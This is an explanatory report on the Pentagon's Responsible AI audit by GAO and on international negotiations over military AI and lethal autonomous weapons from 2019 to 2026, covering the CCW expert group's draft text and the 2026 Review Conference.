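In a non-binding report accompanying the fiscal 2025 defence authorisation bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for an audit of Responsible AI. GAO did the audit between September 2024 and October 2026 and published the results on 14 October. The department told GAO that it had 378 AI use cases (specific situations in which it uses AI) in February 2026. EconoTimes reported that officials thought the true number was probably higher.

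GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. They were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies that deal with intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, also describes one for defeating camouflage. The answers varied considerably:

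| What respondents reported | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| At least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 |
| Oversight bodies in guidance, established or under way | 9 |
| Steps towards oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | 7; the other 3 did not know |
| Operational risks identified | 6 |
| No project requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

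Nine of the ten projects had set up or begun setting up a committee or similar body for oversight, but only six had identified any operational risks. An AI project with no operational risks would be unusual, so the other four had probably not been examined closely enough or were at a very early stage. The three offices that do not know whether anyone will monitor the output are also unlikely to have bought the logs and access that monitoring requires.

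Ten projects are less than 3 per cent of the 378, and GAO warns that the results do not represent the whole department. Respondents answered the survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025, months before Hegseth's strategy, though GAO updated the project summaries until March 2026. The answers therefore describe how offices followed the older guidance and cannot show whether the strategy's emphasis on speed made compliance better or worse.

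In Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps respondent reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. A team building the video tool would probably need them there, because the tool's footage and test results are likely to be classified. An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers were not transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. Stronger audit rights would help, provided the department negotiates them before signing the contract.

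The central programme was also understaffed. The department authorised ten Responsible AI posts in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also highlights this gap. In August 2025, the department moved the CDAO from the Deputy Secretary's direct supervision to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 implementation plan were still incomplete.

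The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during this gap they ran into problems that collaboration would have helped to solve. The Air Force, for example, was building an oversight structure and had difficulty finding out what others had done.

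GAO recommended that the department address the staffing needs of the Responsible AI Division and give the council a charter setting out its responsibilities and how often it meets. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce. One is about the timeline for defining who belongs to that workforce. In an August 2024 plan, the department told GAO that it would assign codes to AI work roles by September 2026 but needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. By September 2025, it had provided no further information.

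In an email, the department agreed with both new recommendations. CDAO officials had told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during the reorganisation.

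## International talks on military AI rules, 2019–2026

National Security Memorandum 25 was an internal American policy, so the White House could rescind it with a signature. Governments have also made commitments to one another about military AI, and a ministry writing a risk management framework needs to know how firmly each commitment binds it.

| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
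| Existing law, such as Additional Protocol I | All weapons, means and methods of warfare | Treaties bind their parties; customary rules bind all states |
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Mainly autonomous weapons | None of their own, though some restate existing law |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | All military AI | A political promise by the states that endorse it |
| REAIM summit documents, 2023–2026 | All military AI | A political promise by the states that endorse them |
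| UN General Assembly resolutions, 2024–2025 | Military AI and, separately, autonomous weapons | Recommendations |
| Expert group's elements, 2026 | Autonomous weapons | None, unless states turn them into a treaty |

A risk management framework has to treat existing law as a limit on every decision. A ministry may weigh commitments that are not legally binding against cost and urgency, and the only penalty for breaking them is political.

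### The eleven guiding principles

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces its work on autonomous weapons from informal meetings in 2014 to the creation of a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. In 2019, the parties adopted eleven guiding principles:

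- *Law and responsibility:* The law of armed conflict applies fully to these weapons. People remain responsible for decisions to use them, within a human chain of command, and states must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful.
- *People and machines:* The way people and machines interact should keep the use of these weapons lawful, and can vary with the weapon and the setting. States should also consider how the technology could help them comply with the law.
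- *Risk:* States should consider hacking, proliferation and the danger that terrorists will acquire the weapons. Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment cycle.
- *The talks themselves:* Policymakers should not describe these weapons as if they were people, or hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the issue.

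The principle on risk assessment specifies no method and sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a ministry that follows almost any of the frameworks described earlier already satisfies it. The principle also applies only up to deployment, so it would not require a force to monitor a munition for declining accuracy once it is in service.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The revised version contains ten commitments, all introduced by "should". For the video tool described earlier, they would mean roughly this:

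| States should | For the video tool |
|---|---|
| Have their armed forces adopt and apply the principles | The ministry writes them into its own orders |
| Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep use lawful, and consider how AI could protect civilians | Lawyers examine the tool, which could also flag ambulances |
| Have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | A senior official approves its use in targeting |
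| Minimise unintended bias | Testers compare error rates between regions |
| Make sure that staff exercise appropriate care | Analysts have enough time for each box |
| Make methods, data and documentation auditable by defence staff | The contract gives testers access to them |
| Train users and approvers in the system's limits and in automation bias | Officers practise with planted errors |
| Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | The approval names the terrain and types of vehicle |
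| Test systems throughout their lives, and check that those that keep learning remain safe | Testers repeat the farm-lorry tests after retraining |
| Build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off | Staff can withdraw the tool when errors rise |

The commitment on legal reviews is wider than many national rules because it applies to all military AI capabilities, not just weapons. It could cover a decision-support tool that American weapons reviews leave out. But a state may choose other "appropriate steps" instead, and no outside body checks what it did.

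The February 2023 version of the declaration committed states to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 text left this out. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, not including China or Russia. National Security Memorandum 25 had ordered American military users of AI to follow the declaration, and its rescission ended that order. The international endorsement is separate from the order, but a programme manager now has less reason to consult the declaration.

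### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported its call to action. Israel attended but did not sign, and the organisers did not invite Russia.

South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024. Sixty-one countries endorsed its Blueprint for Action, but China declined. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. The signatories, which included the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Ukraine, affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training.

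These commitments are ordinary parts of a risk management framework, so a ministry would give up little by accepting them. The falling number of signatures probably reflects politics more than the difficulty of the commitments. Human Rights Watch argues that abstract talk of "responsibility" in REAIM documents and the Political Declaration can obscure duties that states already have. A framework could avoid this by listing legal duties separately from voluntary commitments, so that readers can see which ones officials have no power to waive.

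### The General Assembly's wider agenda

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly, which passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2024. The Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on these matters are recommendations. A later resolution, 80/58, led to informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026 among states and other participants. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the discussions as an additional forum for governing military AI.

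The UN General Assembly handles autonomous weapons separately from military AI in general. Its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted on 1 December, affirms that both human rights law and the law of armed conflict apply to these weapons. The military AI discussions can also cover software that recommends targets, summarises intelligence or plans operations, so they are more relevant to the video tool.

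The briefing that Human Rights Watch submitted for the June discussions concentrated on such software. The organization proposed that states develop common good practice on TEVV, risk forecasting, harm mitigation, legal reviews, auditing and reporting, and review after an operation. It also wants a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until stronger safeguards exist.

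Human Rights Watch argues for common testing practice on the grounds that attackers cannot meet their legal duties unless they can foresee how a system will perform. It says that withdrawing a system after it fails in combat is therefore not enough, because the force should have established how the system behaves before fielding it.

The briefing also addresses time pressure. In 2025, British forces tested a prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, in Estonia. Its promoters said it could cut targeting from hours or days to minutes. Like the ICRC, Human Rights Watch argues that choosing a faster method does not excuse skipping a feasible check. Legal reviewers could usefully apply this rule. If a ministry adopts software that leaves analysts thirty seconds per box, the reviewer should ask why the analysts cannot have longer.

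States can agree on common good practice more easily than on a moratorium, since armed forces already use targeting software in war. But good practice would still be voluntary, so a ministry that skipped testing could not be held accountable for breaking a rule.

### The expert group's draft text

In 2023, the CCW parties told the expert group to formulate the elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, kept revising a single draft called the rolling text. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough for negotiations to begin, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

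The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is close to a risk management framework in places. Its measures would apply like this to the munition that searches a valley for missile launchers:

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Wording | What it would mean for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| No use if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Prohibited | If the commander cannot predict what it might hit, it stays on the ground |
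| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Should | Each mission has set limits on all four |
| No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Should | The software cannot extend its own search area |
| Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself | Should | The munition becomes harmless if nobody can recall it |
| Legal review before adoption, and after changes with a significant effect on targeting | Should | Some retraining triggers a new review |
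| Testing, including realistic simulations | Should | Trials include farm lorries and decoys |
| Training for operators and their chain of command | Should | Crews learn which vehicles the munition confuses |
| Measures against unintended bias and automation bias | Should | Staff check for uneven errors and excessive trust |
| Internal investigation and reporting of possible violations | Must | The force keeps the records that investigators need |

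Turning the draft into a treaty would not make all of these controls mandatory, because a binding treaty can contain recommendations and most of the engineering and operational measures use "should". Negotiators would also have to replace that wording with obligations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, called for this change in March, proposing that the life-cycle measures become the basis for legal rules.

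If negotiators did change the verbs, states that conduct reviews only as a matter of policy, such as the United States, would have a treaty duty to review these weapons. Parties to Additional Protocol I already have that duty, so the explicit limits on duration, area and number of engagements would matter more for them, as would the duties to test and train. Officials could no longer waive these controls by arguing that they were only policy.

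The draft gives no numbers for its limits. A state could comply with a duty to limit engagements by setting a maximum of two strikes or ten, although the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle rises steeply with the number of strikes. The limit would protect civilians only if the state also had to justify it with test results for the place where it planned to use the weapon.

### What the group adopted in September 2026

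In July, the chair circulated a draft report with stricter language. It required the targeting functions of autonomous weapons to be adequately predictable and reliable, and called for tests in realistic and variable conditions. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC treated these provisions as essential and also asked states to preserve requirements for traceability and explainability.

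The group adopted its final report by consensus at a meeting dated 4 September, after the chair had stopped the clock to finish it. The report keeps the distinction between prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others, and requires human judgment and control. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists substantial cuts, which it attributes to pressure from certain states, including Russia and the United States. The cuts removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development and to ethical considerations.

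France identified further gaps at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference the following week. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France wanted more work on legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters, the technical features of tests, and accountability in practice. These gaps are serious for risk managers because frequent retraining makes the review of modified systems especially important.

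The report contains an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 4 September that the test is what a system can do, not what its designers intended. A supplier could not exclude the munition from the description by calling it a reconnaissance drone.

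The chair also made a distinction much like the one in the American weapons directive. A "specific group of targets" means a group that personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. A munition that selects which objects within a general class to attack still fits the description.

Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the new phrase could be much broader. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and any of several weapons attack it, so nobody can say in advance which components form the weapon system. The chair thought the two phrases meant the same. If Sari is right, the video tool might need a weapons review when its boxes can feed an autonomous weapon, even if the tool runs on a separate screen. That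 would close part of the gap in national review rules, though Sari doubts whether states clearly intended the broader meaning.

States also disagree about what "must" means in the report. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" only reflects duties a state already has. On that reading, the paragraph on legal reviews gives Türkiye no new duty to conduct them.

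### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. By September, 76 states, including 70 of the 128 parties, had supported negotiations on binding rules. Jurist reports that by the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Because the CCW decides by consensus, this support was not enough on its own to start negotiations.

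Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates continued the talks informally to get around its veto, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*. On 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise under which the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument under the law of armed conflict. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

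#### The United States

In September, the American delegation welcomed the group's report but argued that important questions needed more time, including how existing law applies to these weapons, and when and how states should review modifications. It also pointed to rapid changes in technology and military practice, and proposed specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges between states. In November, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

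More technical work is justified because there is no settled rule on which software updates need a new legal review. But states could do that work while negotiating a treaty, and the December 2025 draft already included a proposed rule. The technology will also keep developing during the talks. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

#### Russia

Russia holds that existing law fully covers AI-enabled weapons, and sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions imposed in advance. It thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts that human control matters, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. In an earlier working paper, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

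Existing law may not give enough guidance on military AI, even though it applies and a more accurate weapon might spare civilians. States already word human control differently, and if each state defines it for itself, an outside reviewer will have no common standard for comparing their definitions.

#### The seven-state bloc

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Supporters argued that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. In September, Austria warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Panama wanted specific prohibitions and restrictions to protect victims of war. It proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if it merely repeated its old mandate.

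Some of the bloc's members softened their position in the final hours. Stanciuc reports that a Brazilian diplomat told Politico these members feared leaving with nothing. The compromise gave them a mandate to write an instrument instead of another round of general discussion, but it leaves their central demand undecided until at least 2028.

#### The ICRC

The ICRC wanted treaty negotiations in 2027 and considered the July draft a sufficient basis for them despite its omissions. It argued that a treaty should do more than restate existing law, and should include the ICRC's earlier proposals to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict other targets to objectives that are military by nature.

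Its August working paper gives three reasons for the ban. Such weapons would endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police could adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals could also acquire them. The limit on objectives would help prevent mistakes such as striking a bus that has returned to civilian use after briefly carrying soldiers.

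After the conference, the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" and pointed to the limits of consensus.

### Using the draft before 2028

A ministry can adopt the draft's measures without waiting for a treaty, and buying a weapon is a practical time to do so. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists a March 2026 briefing on this approach by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Its organisers pointed out that procurement is when states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. A contract for the munition could require a fixed search area, a cap on engagements and tests with civilian lorries. The supplier would then have to meet these terms regardless of the outcome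 of the talks.

States that want binding rules sooner have other routes, such as Article 8 of the CCW, which Panama suggested exploring. It allows a majority of the parties to call for a conference on an additional protocol. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough to request a conference, but the states taking part would still have to agree to adopt a protocol.

They could also negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. That would avoid the veto, but a treaty does not bind states that stay out of it. South Africa, which favours a negotiating mandate, and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums. South Korea argued that rules would be effective only if the major military powers took part.
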